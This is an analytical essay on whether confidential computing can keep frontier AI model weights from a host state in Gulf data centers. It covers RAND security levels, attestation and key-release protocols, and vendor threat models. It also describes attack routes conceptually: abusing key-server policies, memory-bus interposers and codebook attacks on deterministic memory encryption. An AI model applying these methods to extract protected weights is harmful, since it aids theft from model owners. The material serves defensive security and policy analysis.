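# Does Confidential Computing Stop a Host State from Taking AI Model Weights, or Only Make the Theft Costlier?

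## How an enclave is meant to keep model weights from the data center operator

Confidential computing is a set of hardware features that hide data from whoever runs a computer, even while the computer is working on that data. Some proposals for placing American AI chips and models in the Gulf and other foreign countries rely on it. In these proposals, an American company's model runs on chips in a building that a foreign company built or runs, and that a foreign government can enter. The American company wants to sell access to the model there without handing over the model itself.

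An enclave has to protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organization RAND, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. RAND estimated that running a finished model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens, which are fragments of words. These are old figures for old models, but the gap between the cost of making weights and the cost of using stolen ones is the reason to steal them. A thief who copies the weights needs computers to run them on and the model's architecture (the layout of its calculations), which the thief may be able to work out from the weights. The owner's usage limits and monitoring do not apply to the copy.

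### The data centers in question

The largest project is a campus in Abu Dhabi with 5 gigawatts of planned capacity, which the American and Emirati presidents unveiled in May 2025. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the Emirati company G42 builds the campus, several American companies share in operating it, and only American hyperscalers (the biggest cloud companies) and approved cloud providers may use its computing power. The roles are more clearly divided in the first phase, a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE. G42 builds the cluster, and OpenAI and Oracle operate it, according to the official Emirati announcement *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (mohamedbinzayed.ae, 2025).

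Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, who controls G42, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters dispatch in The Straits Times. The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE were due to come online in 2026, but the war with Iran has changed the plans for the rest. Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE in March 2026, and Reuters' sources expect the single campus to become a network of sites across the country, some of them underground, protected by interceptors and jamming equipment. G42 says work is going ahead as planned. If the sources are right, protecting the sites from missiles will probably bring the Emirati state closer to the machines than the original design did.

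Saudi Arabia's counterpart is Humain, which the kingdom's Public Investment Fund set up in May 2025. *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026) gives its targets as 1.9 gigawatts by 2030 and over 6 gigawatts by 2034. *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (MEED, 2026) reports that Humain and its partner DataVolt have begun the first 100 megawatts of a 1.5-gigawatt campus at Oxagon on the Red Sea. In October 2026 Humain announced another 84 megawatts with the chip maker NVIDIA, including 50 for an unnamed American customer, according to *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (The National, 2026). *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026) reports that the deal covers around 27,000 processors and that a separate 500-megawatt center, which Elon Musk announced with Humain in November 2025,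 will also run on NVIDIA chips. A new US export status lets the UAE's G42 buy advanced chips without a license until 2027, but Saudi Arabia does not have that status yet.

American companies have their own reasons to build data centers in the Gulf. AGSI's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer* cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed an AI data center in their area, and an International Energy Agency estimate that grid constraints could delay about a fifth of planned projects. So the security of model weights in Gulf data centers will probably remain an issue.

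A data center's operator is the company that runs it and has administrative and physical access to its machines. The operator of Stargate UAE is American, while Humain is an arm of the Saudi state. An American operator can choose its own technicians, which offers some protection. But the host state, the government of the country where the data center stands, can give orders to any company on its soil and send its own people into the building. The operator's nationality changes how many people would have to know about a theft, but the host state has final control over access to the machines either way.

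### Two things a safeguard can claim

Suppose a tenant keeps private papers in a safe, in an apartment to which the landlord has a key. If the tenant says the landlord cannot read the papers, that is an assurance claim. It names an attacker and holds that this attacker cannot succeed, so it needs grounds, such as a test in which locksmiths with the landlord's tools worked on the same model of safe for a weekend and failed to open it. If the tenant says the landlord would have to hire a locksmith, lose an afternoon and leave a hole in the door, that is a cost claim. It may well be true, and it may be reason enough to buy the safe. But its value depends on the landlord's budget and willingness to risk being caught, and it is worth little if the landlord already employs locksmiths or the tenant never comes home to see the hole.

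The Confidential Computing Consortium, the technology's trade body, wants to reduce a platform owner's access to protected data until that route is "not an economically or logically viable attack during execution". This reads like a claim about cost. The phrase appears in *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by Pattern Labs, an AI security company, and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. A government that wants a frontier model may find an attack worthwhile even when a cloud company with customers to lose would not. RAND also cautions, about attack costs in general, that a state that already maintains the necessary tools and teams pays only the marginal cost of using them again, which is far less than an attacker starting from nothing would pay.

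### Who the attacker is

A threat model lists the attackers and attacks that a product is designed to resist, and those it is not. A claim that a product is secure makes sense only relative to its threat model. For AI weights, the most widely used vocabulary is RAND's, which sorts attacks into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC1 to OC5) and defines five matching security levels (SL1 to SL5).

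| Attacker class | Operations it covers | Definition of the matching security level |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyist hackers, and more experienced ones who fire off untargeted attacks | SL1: can likely thwart amateur attempts |
| OC2 | Professional hackers working alone, and capable groups on low-priority jobs | SL2: can likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts |
| OC3 | Famous criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3: can likely thwart crime syndicates or insiders |
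| OC4 | State-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies, and the routine work of the top cyber powers, which can mount over 100 such operations a year | SL4: can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions |
| OC5 | The handful of operations that the most capable states put first | SL5: one could plausibly claim that it thwarts most of these |

The wording weakens toward the bottom of the table. Even SL5 does not guarantee security, and RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach that level. Any claim that weights are secure is therefore about how likely they are to be protected against a named class of attacker, which is still a much stronger claim than that theft would be expensive. RAND first lists confidential computing among its measures at SL4. The experts RAND interviewed overwhelmingly agreed that it was the right strategic next step, but RAND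 described the technology in mid-2024 as nascent and not ready for production.

A host state does not fit neatly into any row, because RAND's scale measures skill and resources, and its analysis mostly assumes a foreign government trying to get at the weights in secret from outside. RAND acknowledges that companies will find their weights significantly harder to secure than the rest of the study implies in places where intelligence services have a record of using state power for operations on their own soil. Its catalogue of 38 ways to steal weights includes direct physical access to sensitive systems, armed break-in and military takeover. An outside attacker would use these only in desperation, but a host state may get the same access with an inspection order. A government with middling hackers can therefore start with access that the best foreign agency would struggle to get.

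### Why encryption alone does not do the job

Encryption protects a file well while it is stored on a disk or sent over a network, but the file is harder to protect while it is being used. A model produces an answer by multiplying its inputs by its weights, layer after layer. In the simplest case, a layer takes a list of numbers *x* and a table of weights *W* and computes *Wx*, and the hardware that does the multiplying needs the unencrypted numbers in *W*. Today's largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic.

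Homomorphic encryption could in principle keep the weights encrypted while the model runs, because it lets a computer calculate on encrypted numbers and get an encrypted result. Pattern Labs and Anthropic considered it and concluded that it was not yet usable at the scale and speed that AI requires. So the weights have to be unencrypted somewhere in the building whenever the model is running, and the designer can only choose where.

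Confidential computing puts the model weights inside an enclave, a hardware-isolated area whose memory the machine's other software cannot read. Engineers also call it a trusted execution environment, or TEE. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes AMD's version, SEV-SNP, in which the enclave is an entire virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical one with others. A program called the hypervisor runs all the virtual machines on a server and can normally see everything inside them. To prevent this, a small separate processor on the same chip as the main one generates a secret key for each enclave, and circuits in the memory controller use that key to encrypt the enclave's data before it goes to the memory modules. The data is readable only inside the processor chip, so a hypervisor that reads the enclave's memory gets only ciphertext.

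The model owner, the AI company whose weights are at stake, may be in San Francisco while the machine running its model is in Abu Dhabi. The owner needs evidence that the machine is running the right program in a real enclave, and isn't an ordinary computer that the operator has set up to give false answers. Attestation is meant to provide that evidence. The hardware produces a statement of which code is running in which kind of enclave, and signs it with a secret attestation key kept inside the processor.

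### Key release, step by step

A short protocol combines these parts. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a reference design for it. The chip details below are for AMD hardware and come from Asad and colleagues.

1. The model owner encrypts the weights on its own premises and sends the encrypted file to ordinary storage in the data center. The decryption key stays behind on the owner's key server.
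2. The operator's software starts an enclave from an agreed program file. The program is a general-purpose loader that can fetch, decrypt and run a model. It contains no secrets, because the operator has the file and could pick it apart. The security processor on the chip draws a fresh memory key from a hardware random number generator and loads it into the memory controller, out of the hypervisor's reach.
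3. The hardware measures the enclave. That is, it computes a hash of the starting contents, a short fingerprint that comes out differently if anyone has altered the program. The enclave also creates a one-time pair of keys, one public and one private. Fingerprint and public key go into a report, and the hardware signs the report with a key that derives from fuses set in the chip at the factory.
4. The report travels over the operator's network to the key server, which checks that the signature leads back to the chip maker's certificates and that the fingerprint belongs to the agreed program. If either check fails, nothing further happens.
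5. If both succeed, the server encrypts the weights' decryption key with the one-time public key and sends it back. The operator can record this message but cannot open it, since the private half of the pair exists only in the enclave's memory.
6. The enclave decrypts the weights and hands them to the accelerator, the specialized chip that does the multiplying, and the model begins to answer questions.

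NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing for AI* describes the same sequence, with a separate service to check the evidence and a "key broker" to release the key. It says that even administrators with full privileges will see nothing.

The last step is complicated because the accelerator is a separate chip from the main processor, and the weights have to cross from one to the other. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe several arrangements. In the cleanest, the accelerator has its own enclave and receives the decryption key directly, so the main processor only passes along ciphertext that it cannot read. More commonly, both chips have enclaves, and the main processor's enclave decrypts the weights, re-encrypts them for the accelerator and sends them across. NVIDIA's design pairs enclaves on both chips. An older accelerator without these features can be attached to the main processor's enclave, but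 then the weights cross between the chips unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic concede that this arrangement is not fully secure.

When the main processor and the accelerator both have enclaves, the weights are only as safe as the weaker one. Even a perfectly secure accelerator does not help if someone can read the main processor's enclave, because the plaintext passes through there first. Large models also run across many accelerators connected by fast links, and the guide by Pattern Labs and Anthropic does not cover the security of those links.

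The protocol protects terabytes of a frontier model's weights with one short decryption key. The key server decides whether to release that key by checking a signed report, so the secrecy of the weights depends on the signature in step 3. The server cannot see which machine is making the request, and anyone who can produce a valid signature over the right fingerprint will receive the key, whatever machine they use.

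Asad and colleagues stress that even with a genuine signature, a fingerprint identifies a program but does not show how it behaves. If the agreed program has a hidden flaw, the hardware will still attest to the flawed program. The two parties therefore also need to settle who builds it. If the operator compiles the program alone, the model owner cannot rule out that a function for copying out the weights was added during the build. Pattern Labs and Anthropic prefer a reproducible build, in which both parties independently compile the same source code and compare the results bit for bit.

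### Where the key server stands

The protocol works only if the party it is meant to guard against cannot reach the key server. The most convenient setup violates this condition. Cloud companies offer key management services with ready-made rules that release a key only to an enclave with a specified fingerprint, so a model owner who rents machines from a cloud company will be inclined to keep the key with the same company.

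Those rules are software settings, and whoever administers the service can change them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a case on Amazon's cloud in which an intruder gains access to the model owner's administrator account, finds the encrypted weights in storage, identifies the key that encrypted them, edits the policy to give himself permission, and decrypts them. He never has to defeat the enclave's hardware protections. A cloud company that wanted the weights could take them more easily, because it has both network and physical access to the key service. More generally, Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that if someone other than the model owner controls a key server and only software policies protect it, the server's host can decrypt the weights as soon as it has the encrypted file. The operator of a Gulf data center has had that file since step 1.

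Alternatively, the model owner can run the key server on its own machines, presumably at home, so that the operator cannot edit the policy. The owner must then build a secure server, expose it to the internet and verify attestation reports correctly, which is easy to get wrong. It must also keep its list of acceptable fingerprints up to date. If an old version of the loader has a vulnerability and the server still accepts that version's fingerprint, the operator can start the old version, pass attestation without faking anything, and exploit the vulnerability to break in. In return for taking on this work and risk, the owner gets a log of every key release and the ability to stop releasing keys. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that for especially dangerous models the server stay offline except when an enclave needs to load weights.

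A third design generates the key inside the enclave, so it never exists anywhere else. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's two highest security levels as effectively requiring this. The design removes the server as a target. For weights going abroad, however, it puts the key in the foreign building from the outset, and the owner must still rely on an attestation report to judge whether the enclave is real before entrusting any weights to it. Security then depends entirely on the hardware in the rack, so this may be the right choice only if that hardware can resist people with physical access to it.

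### What stays in the host's hands

Even if the model owner does all this properly, with an audited loader and a key server in the United States, the operator still has a great deal, and so does the host state through the operator.

| Stage | What the host still holds |
|---|---|
| The encrypted weights arrive | The network link and the disks, and so a complete encrypted copy that it can keep for as long as it likes |
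| The enclave starts | The operating system and hypervisor, which decide when the enclave runs and which stretch of physical memory it gets; the power supply; the memory modules and the slots they sit in |
| The hardware measures and signs | The processor itself, with the attestation key inside it |
| The key server checks and replies | The route that both messages take, which it can record, delay or cut |
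| The enclave decrypts the weights and passes them on | The memory modules again, now holding the weights under the processor's memory encryption; the slots and cables between processor and accelerator; the links from one accelerator to the next |
| Throughout | The room: its doors, cameras, technicians and visitor log |

Some of the things the host controls pose little risk to the weights. The host can stop the model by cutting the power, but that doesn't let it read the model, and AMD's design doesn't promise availability. The encrypted copy on disk is useless without the key, although Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that thieves may store such files in case a later leak or mathematical advance makes them readable. The processor and memory modules pose a greater risk, because the processor contains the secret that makes attestation believable and the modules receive the enclave's data every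 time it leaves the chip.

### Attacks through software and attacks by hand

Enclaves are designed to protect their contents from a hostile hypervisor. Asad and colleagues assume that the hypervisor can read and write any part of the host's memory and change the tables that map the enclave's memory onto physical chips. It can also interrupt the enclave at any time, freeze it, copy it, move it to another machine, and impersonate the devices it talks to. A tenant on an ordinary server would have no defense against these attacks, but most of them fail on SEV-SNP. Reading the enclave's memory yields ciphertext, and if the hypervisor swaps one page of memory for another or restores an old one, a hardware check raises an error that the enclave can catch.

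The software defense has gaps too. An enclave shares caches and other internal parts of the processor with the hypervisor, so an attacker can sometimes infer secrets from timing or access patterns. AMD has closed some of these side channels but does not claim to have closed them all. An attacker can also exploit a bug in the loader, as they could outside an enclave. Still, chip makers treat most such leaks as defects to reduce, and enclaves give model owners real protection against a rogue administrator who attacks only through software.

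Asad and colleagues write that the threat model excludes physical attacks such as tapping the memory bus (the wires between processor and memory), disturbing the chip's voltage to provoke errors, and opening the chip package. They describe this exclusion as architectural rather than a gap that a future version will close, though they note that AMD has begun to narrow it. The design accounts for an adversarial technician who handles a switched-off server, but it assumes that the party hosting the running machine will not physically attack it.

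In most clouds, one company both runs the hypervisor and owns the building. Asad and colleagues accept that a customer must therefore trust the company with physical access to the servers while distrusting its control of the software. This is defensible for a commercial cloud, because one bad employee can copy a customer's data through a software back door and may leave no trace. Wiring into running servers takes equipment, time and several people, and a company caught doing it would lose its other customers. A government that wants the weights, and can order the operator to cooperate, does not face those deterrents in the same form.

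The same reliance appears in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's guide. They tell the designer to assume that an attacker completely controls every machine outside the enclave, which seems to cover a hostile operator. But one of the guarantees the scheme depends on must come from the service provider, who has to assure the model owner that nobody has extracted the hardware's signing key. That guarantee is circular when the suspected thief is the service provider or the state behind it. Whether this matters in practice depends on how hard it is to physically extract the key with a tool such as an interposer, a small circuit that fits between a memory module and its slot.

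## What advocates and vendors say confidential computing achieves

Companies and research groups that sell or recommend enclaves describe them differently in different documents. A company may write on one page that nobody in the data center can see a customer's data, and on another that its enclaves do not defend against physical attacks. Besides assurance claims and cost claims, these documents contain two other kinds of claim. Many are conditional assurances, such as a promise that the host cannot read the data unless it physically attacks the machine. Others are detection claims, which allow that the host might read the data but hold that the customer would find out. The value of a conditional assurance depends on how likely its condition is to hold, and a detection claim matters only if discovery would hurt the thief. For weights in a Gulf data center, the most important condition is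 that nobody physically attacks a running machine.

### The Consortium's definition and its exceptions

Google, Microsoft, IBM and Intel helped found the Confidential Computing Consortium in 2019, according to a timeline on the security blog Unmitigated Risk. The Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) defines confidential computing as protecting data in use by processing it inside an attested, hardware-enforced enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic use this definition. The Consortium excludes enclaves that rely on software alone, because whoever controls a lower layer of a machine can get around the protections in the layers above.

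The Consortium says an enclave gives "a level of assurance" that outsiders cannot read or alter the data inside, or alter the program that processes it. These outsiders may include the operating system, the administrators, the service provider, the infrastructure's owner and "anyone else with physical access to the hardware". Taken alone, this description of outsiders includes a host state.

Later in the same paper, the Consortium is more cautious and claims only that confidential computing makes attacks costlier. Right after stating its goal of making access by the platform's owner "not an economically or logically viable attack", it explains that this wording assumes a certain type of attacker, and that nation states and some academic institutions may weigh the costs differently. It adds that no "absolute security" exists and that enclaves can "raise the bar significantly".

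The Consortium sorts physical attacks by how much time and intrusion they take. It counts "basic" ones as in scope, meaning an enclave should generally deal with them. These include pulling data out of chilled memory modules, monitoring the bus and the caches, and plugging an attack device into an existing port. Attacks that need long or invasive access, such as scraping open a chip or probing it with an electron microscope, are out of scope. So is tampering with a processor or its keys during manufacture.

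AMD puts tapping the memory bus outside the threat model of SEV-SNP, even though an interposer under a memory module monitors the bus and so seems to belong among the basic attacks. The Consortium warns that protection against some in-scope attacks varies widely between chips, and that vendors disagree about others, such as replaying old memory contents. Still, someone who read only the Consortium's paper would probably conclude that an enclave resists tapping of the memory bus, which is wrong for SEV-SNP, one of the main products on the market.

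The Consortium's assurance of confidentiality also assumes that the machine's owner cannot infer secrets through side channels, but the Consortium gives an example in which the owner can. A common cryptographic operation multiplies a point on a curve by a secret number *n*, working through *n* one binary digit at a time. For each 0 the processor does a doubling, and for each 1 a doubling and an addition. The extra addition changes the power consumption, so someone measuring the processor's power can read *n* digit by digit. A programmer can prevent this by inserting a dummy addition for every 0. The Consortium therefore holds chip makers, other suppliers and application programmers jointly responsible for closing side channels, so the protection of the weights depends partly on how well the loader is written.

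Customers trust their hosts to different degrees, and that trust can change. The Consortium suggests several ways to find grounds for relying on an enclave, including assessment by an independent laboratory and audits of open-source components. Three years later, *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from France's national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, described the technology as a significant extra layer of defense that has vulnerabilities and "lacks security certifications". ANSSI, which does not sell enclaves, writes that correct use "may raise the complexity of attacks from the host", meaning that it makes attacks harder rather than impossible.

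### RAND's conditions

RAND was more exacting about physical attacks. In the appendix that explains its SL4 measures, all of which carry over to SL5, RAND attaches three conditions to the use of enclaves:

- The enclave must include protections against physical attacks.
- The key that encrypts the weights must originate inside the enclave and stay there.
- The enclave may run only signed code that someone has audited. The code must return the model's answers and nothing else, and in particular must be unable to output the weights or the key.

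RAND's assurance was conditional, and RAND noted that in 2024 the enclaves in GPUs, the usual accelerators for AI, did not meet its condition on physical attacks. A company that only switched on its GPUs' confidential mode that year had therefore not done what RAND recommended.

RAND did not expect an enclave to protect the weights alone, either. At SL4 it calls for guards and digital systems on every route to the machines, so that no one person or pair can reach them without further approval. It also calls for hardware limits on outgoing traffic that would let out only a small share of the weights in a year, such as 5 percent, and for four independent layers of security, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. From SL3 upward, it wants the AI company or a high-end security firm to run physical security, rather than the building's owner. An AI company can arrange all this in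 its own data center, but any guards it hires in the Gulf cannot turn away the state.

For SL5, RAND describes a device that, as far as it knew, nobody had built. It would be based on a hardware security module, a sealed device that lets its owner use a secret key without ever releasing it. The weights would stay inside along with the key, and a tamperproof enclosure would surround the enclave. RAND asks that the enclosure conform to "Security Level 6" of FIPS 140-3, the American standard for cryptographic modules, although the standard stops at level 4. It adds that conformity might not be enough and suggests asking national security agencies for advice. By RAND's reasoning, an ordinary enclave is not adequate protection against the most capable states, even in a building that the model owner controls.

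### What Pattern Labs and Anthropic promise

The guide that Pattern Labs and Anthropic published in June 2025 presents enclaves as the basis for systems that can meet every party's requirements. The model owner wants to keep the weights secret without having to trust the company that runs the machines, and that company wants to assure the others "that it cannot access their weights and data". One use the guide lists is installing a model on a customer's own premises without sharing the model with the customer. In that case the customer controls the building, much as a host state does.

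Later passages attach conditions to "cannot access", which is an unconditional assurance when read alone. The conditions include the provider's guarantee about the signing key and a list of risks, among them "physical access attacks, such as cold boot attacks", in which somebody cuts the power and reads the memory modules before their contents fade. Pattern Labs and Anthropic class this as a systemic risk, one that a designer inherits from the underlying components however carefully they build the rest. They say that some systemic risks may fall outside the threat model, but do not specify which.

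To address systemic risks, they recommend watching for newly disclosed vulnerabilities, installing patches promptly and, at SL5, employing experts to look for undiscovered flaws. This is good advice for software, but it does little against a device on the memory bus.

When Pattern Labs and Anthropic define their threat model, they quote the Consortium's sentence about viable attacks but omit the next one, which is about nation states. So a reader could easily mistake the powerful attacker they then describe for a government.

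Pattern Labs and Anthropic also give an example of a better-supported assurance. Amazon designed its Nitro servers to keep its own staff out entirely and wrote that guarantee into its terms of service, and the security firm NCC Group examined the claim. Customers can hold Amazon to the contract, and Amazon could lose business if it broke the guarantee. But the guarantee covers Amazon's own operators and does not bind a government that enters the building.

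Their guide also recommends that the model owner log key releases "in order to track down illicit uses". But if an attacker forges the attestation report well enough, the illicit release looks the same in the log as a legitimate one.

### What the chip makers promise and exclude

NVIDIA's technical documentation is more careful than its general introduction, in which it promises that even administrators will see nothing. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* sets out the parties to a deployment, what each controls, and what each must not receive. The platform operator runs the physical servers and network and launches enclaves, but must not receive unencrypted weights, keys or the contents of the enclave's memory. NVIDIA says anyone with privileged access, including data center staff, should also be unable to see these "through normal platform control". The document then lists what the technology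 does not protect against, ending with side channels and physical attack.

NVIDIA's claim covers only "normal platform control". NVIDIA says that a technician who logs in to the server, copies its disks and tries to dump the enclave's memory with administrative tools will not get the weights. It makes no claim about a technician who opens the case and puts an interposer under a memory module, not even that the attempt would be expensive.

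NVIDIA also still trusts the operator to keep the service available, launch enclaves correctly and run the platform in the approved way. That trust is reasonable when the operator is a commercial supplier under contract, but harder to justify when it is Humain, an arm of the state that the weights may need protecting from. For sensitive deployments, NVIDIA suggests further checks such as source code review, outside audits and reproducible builds, but all of these concern software.

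AMD also excludes physical attacks, so the two companies' positions are much the same. Both offer assurance against an operator who attacks through software, but not against one who tampers with the hardware.

The history of enclaves may explain part of this. Unmitigated Risk traces enclaves inside processors to digital rights management on desktop computers, the technology that stops people from copying films they have paid to watch. Cloud companies later adopted the idea for servers shared by many customers, and researchers soon found software attacks on the enclaves. In 2018 an attack called Foreshadow read arbitrary memory from SGX, Intel's enclave technology, and others followed in 2019. Vendors had many software flaws to fix before they turned to the memory bus. Digital rights management also had to guard against the machine's owner, but a pirate could usually find a copy of the film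 that was easier to get elsewhere, while a government may be able to reach a frontier model's weights in only one building.

### Enclaves in proposals for foreign data centers

*Global Compute and National Security* (Egan 2025), a report for the Washington think tank CNAS, presents confidential computing as a safeguard against American cloud providers. The report argues that the United States should supply computing power to partners abroad while keeping frontier AI training at home and among its closest allies. Foreign customers fear that American cloud services will expose their data to American surveillance or legal demands, so the report recommends that Washington promote technology to prevent this, including confidential computing. With enclaves, Egan writes, "even the cloud provider cannot see the customer's data in unencrypted form". One of Egan's examples is the cloud that Microsoft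 is developing for the Abu Dhabi government with the Emirati firm Core42.

This proposal is meant to protect an Emirati customer's data from an American cloud company. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat the confidentiality of a user's data and the confidentiality of the model as separate goals, although one enclave can serve both. The exclusion of physical attacks matters much less for protecting data than for protecting weights. An American company that physically tapped its own servers in Abu Dhabi would have to do so in a building the Emirati government can inspect, and it would risk its foreign business. A government that wanted the weights would be working on its own territory. So even if enclaves keep American companies from reading Emirati data, that does not show that they would keep the Emirati state from taking American weights.

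Egan names other measures for other threats. For the UAE and Saudi Arabia, Egan asks for "security measures and safeguards" to ensure that neither country overtakes the United States in computing power. Egan also proposes chips whose location the exporter can verify, to help against smuggling to China, and international guidelines for the physical security of data centers and the chip supply chain. A government could include enclaves in a general package of safeguards, but in calling for such a package, Egan is not specifically recommending enclaves to protect weights.

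Egan argues that the United States should undertake frontier projects abroad only with its most trusted partners, Australia and the United Kingdom. Egan suggests Pine Gap as a precedent, a remote intelligence facility in central Australia that the United States and Australia established by treaty in 1966. The US government operates it with American and Australian staff. This approach relies on a friendly host government and American control of the site, and advocates of enclaves hope to make both less necessary.

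The newsletter writer elsiejang1 links enclaves to exported weights more directly. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* says that the cloud provider "cannot see inside the enclave", and connects this to keeping weights secure "in potential export regimes". A Gulf data center raises this same threat, but elsiejang1 gives the assurance without conditions. A personal newsletter is little evidence of what governments intend, but it does show how the claim can sound by the time it reaches people who think about export policy.

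### How the condition on physical attacks gets lost

RAND's recommendation has been restated in several shorter versions, and readers can trace the condition through them. RAND wrote some of these itself. The summary at the front of its report lists confidential computing among the urgent priorities for AI companies (RAND, 2024). A year later, Pattern Labs and Anthropic restated the recommendation in a guide, which Pattern Labs (since renamed Irregular) then announced in a short post on its website.

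| Version | What it tells the reader about enclaves | What remains of the condition |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, appendix | Use them from SL4 upward, on three conditions | The full condition, and a note that GPU enclaves failed it |
| RAND, overview of SL4 | "Confidential computing (when available)" | A pointer to the appendix |
| RAND, summary | Adopt them to secure the weights during use and reduce the attack surface | Nothing, though RAND warns that this is harder to implement than its other priorities |
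| Pattern Labs and Anthropic | RAND strongly recommends them at SL4 and SL5, given three assurances | The condition, without the note about GPUs |
| Irregular, announcement | The model runs "completely invisible to the outside world" | Nothing |

The condition is probably shortened to "when available" or left out for lack of space. An appendix has room for the condition and a note on whether current products meet it, but a list of priorities or an announcement does not. A misreading by outsiders cannot explain the change, because Dan Lahav, the chief executive of Irregular, co-wrote the RAND report, and his company co-wrote the guide.

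But hardware can be available without being resistant to physical attack. NVIDIA sells GPUs with confidential computing but excludes physical attack from what it promises, so its claims would not satisfy RAND's condition. A government official working from the summary could still treat the requirement as met, which the appendix would not allow. Pattern Labs and Anthropic may have dropped the note about GPUs because it was a year old, though they do not claim that newer hardware meets the condition.

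Irregular's announcement makes the strongest claim. It calls enclaves one part of a larger security system, which is fair, and describes a service in which "no party needs to trust another with their confidential information". But the guide it announces requires the model owner to trust the provider's word that the root of the scheme is intact.

Specialists also shorten the claim. Schneier (2025) writes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that an enclave "can keep the cloud provider from seeing what is being computed". He then describes TEE.fail, an attack that defeats the latest enclaves of all three chip makers using a small piece of hardware under a memory module and control of the operating system. A cloud provider controls both the memory slot and the operating system.

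ANSSI's claim that enclaves make attacks by the host harder remains true without its qualifications, whereas the claim that "the provider cannot access the weights" is false without them if the provider is willing to open the server's case.

### Whether advocates have oversold enclaves

Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025), a copy of an Ars Technica article by the security reporter Dan Goodin, accuses companies of encouraging people to expect that enclaves would provide private computing in untrusted data centers. Goodin lists the companies and writes that anyone who expected this should think again.

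Some of these examples are stronger than others. Goodin fairly complains that Microsoft's marketing describes the protections at length but doesn't mention that they exclude physical attacks. Meta, paraphrasing the Consortium, wrote that confidential computing protects against malicious system administrators, among others. If Meta exaggerated, the Consortium is partly responsible, because its own list of outsiders also includes anyone with physical access.

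Cloudflare's claim is narrower. According to Wombatech, the company says it uses AMD's memory encryption to protect data if somebody steals a server. A thief normally has to unplug a server to take it, and AMD's design accounts for attacks on a switched-off machine, so Cloudflare may well be right.

Goodin also quotes Anthropic as saying that the enclave "includes protections against physical attacks". The same words appear in Anthropic's guide with Pattern Labs, but there they state RAND's condition, which a model owner must make sure is met before relying on an enclave. If Goodin meant that passage, he misread a requirement as a claim that the enclave already has these protections.

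Defenders of the technology can fairly reply that the careful texts mostly stated their limits from the start. RAND put physical attacks first among its conditions, NVIDIA and AMD exclude them from their threat models, and the Consortium warned that states might calculate differently. The main exception is that the Consortium counts bus monitoring as in scope, although a leading product does not resist it.

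This reply answers most of the criticism of the engineers, but it gives little support to an export policy that relies on enclaves. An assurance that excludes physical attacks may suit a bank that rents cloud servers, but physical access to the hardware is the main advantage a host state has over other thieves.

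## How a memory-bus interposer breaks an enclave

Anyone who opens a server's case can reach the memory bus, the wires between the processor and its memory modules. Nearly all the data an enclave works on crosses these wires, because the processor's caches hold only a small part of it. The processor encrypts the data first, so anyone tapping the bus records only ciphertext. Researchers have still extracted secrets from enclaves this way, at first with a professional analyzer and later with second-hand parts. None of these attacks had to break the cipher, and most exploit repetition in the ciphertext.

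### Why equal data gives equal ciphertext

AES, the standard cipher in these processors, turns a block of 16 bytes into a scrambled block of the same size under a secret key. If a processor applied AES alone, a given block would look the same everywhere in memory, and an observer could see which parts of memory matched. Intel's processors therefore use a mode called AES-XTS, more common on disks, which according to Intel (2022) also takes the data's physical address into account. Leaving out a small adjustment for the block's position within its line of memory, the processor computes

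*T* = AES(*K*₂, *a*)

*C* = AES(*K*₁, *P* ⊕ *T*) ⊕ *T*

Here *P* is the plaintext block, *a* is its address, *C* is the ciphertext, and *K*₁ and *K*₂ are secret keys. The sign ⊕ is XOR, which compares two strings of bits and gives a 1 wherever they differ. AMD's SEV-SNP uses a closely related mode called AES-XEX (De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues, 2025, *BadRAM*).

Because of *T*, the same block encrypts to unrelated ciphertexts at two different addresses, and ciphertext moved to another address decrypts to garbage. But the memory encryption is deterministic, because nothing in the formula changes with time. If an enclave writes the same block to the same address twice under the same keys, the same ciphertext crosses the bus both times.

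Intel (2026), in a technical paper on memory protection, calls the method a "codebook". Each 64-byte line of memory holds four blocks, and an attacker who watches for long enough can build a separate dictionary for each block. Intel says the encryption keeps data confidential only from someone who sees the ciphertext once, such as a thief who cuts the power and reads the modules. Intel's table lists confidentiality against physical attacks in general as "Partial" and protection against replayed data as "No".

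Intel's first version of SGX did not have this weakness, because its encryption mixed in a value that changed at every write. But keeping track of those values limited how much memory it could protect. When Lee, Jung and colleagues attacked this version in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2019), the largest protected region on any Intel processor was 93.5 MB, enough for fewer than 50 million weights at two bytes each. According to *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, Intel switched to deterministic encryption to raise the limit to 1 TB, from 512 MB on later chips of the first version. So the enclaves large enough for a frontier model use the weaker encryption.

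### How repetition exposes a signing key

Suppose an enclave keeps a yes-or-no answer at one address and rewrites it every minute. An observer on the bus sees the ciphertexts 7F, 7F, 2C and 7F (real ones are longer). The observer cannot decrypt them, but can see that the third answer differs from the rest. An observer who knows that the program always writes "no" first can work out every answer.

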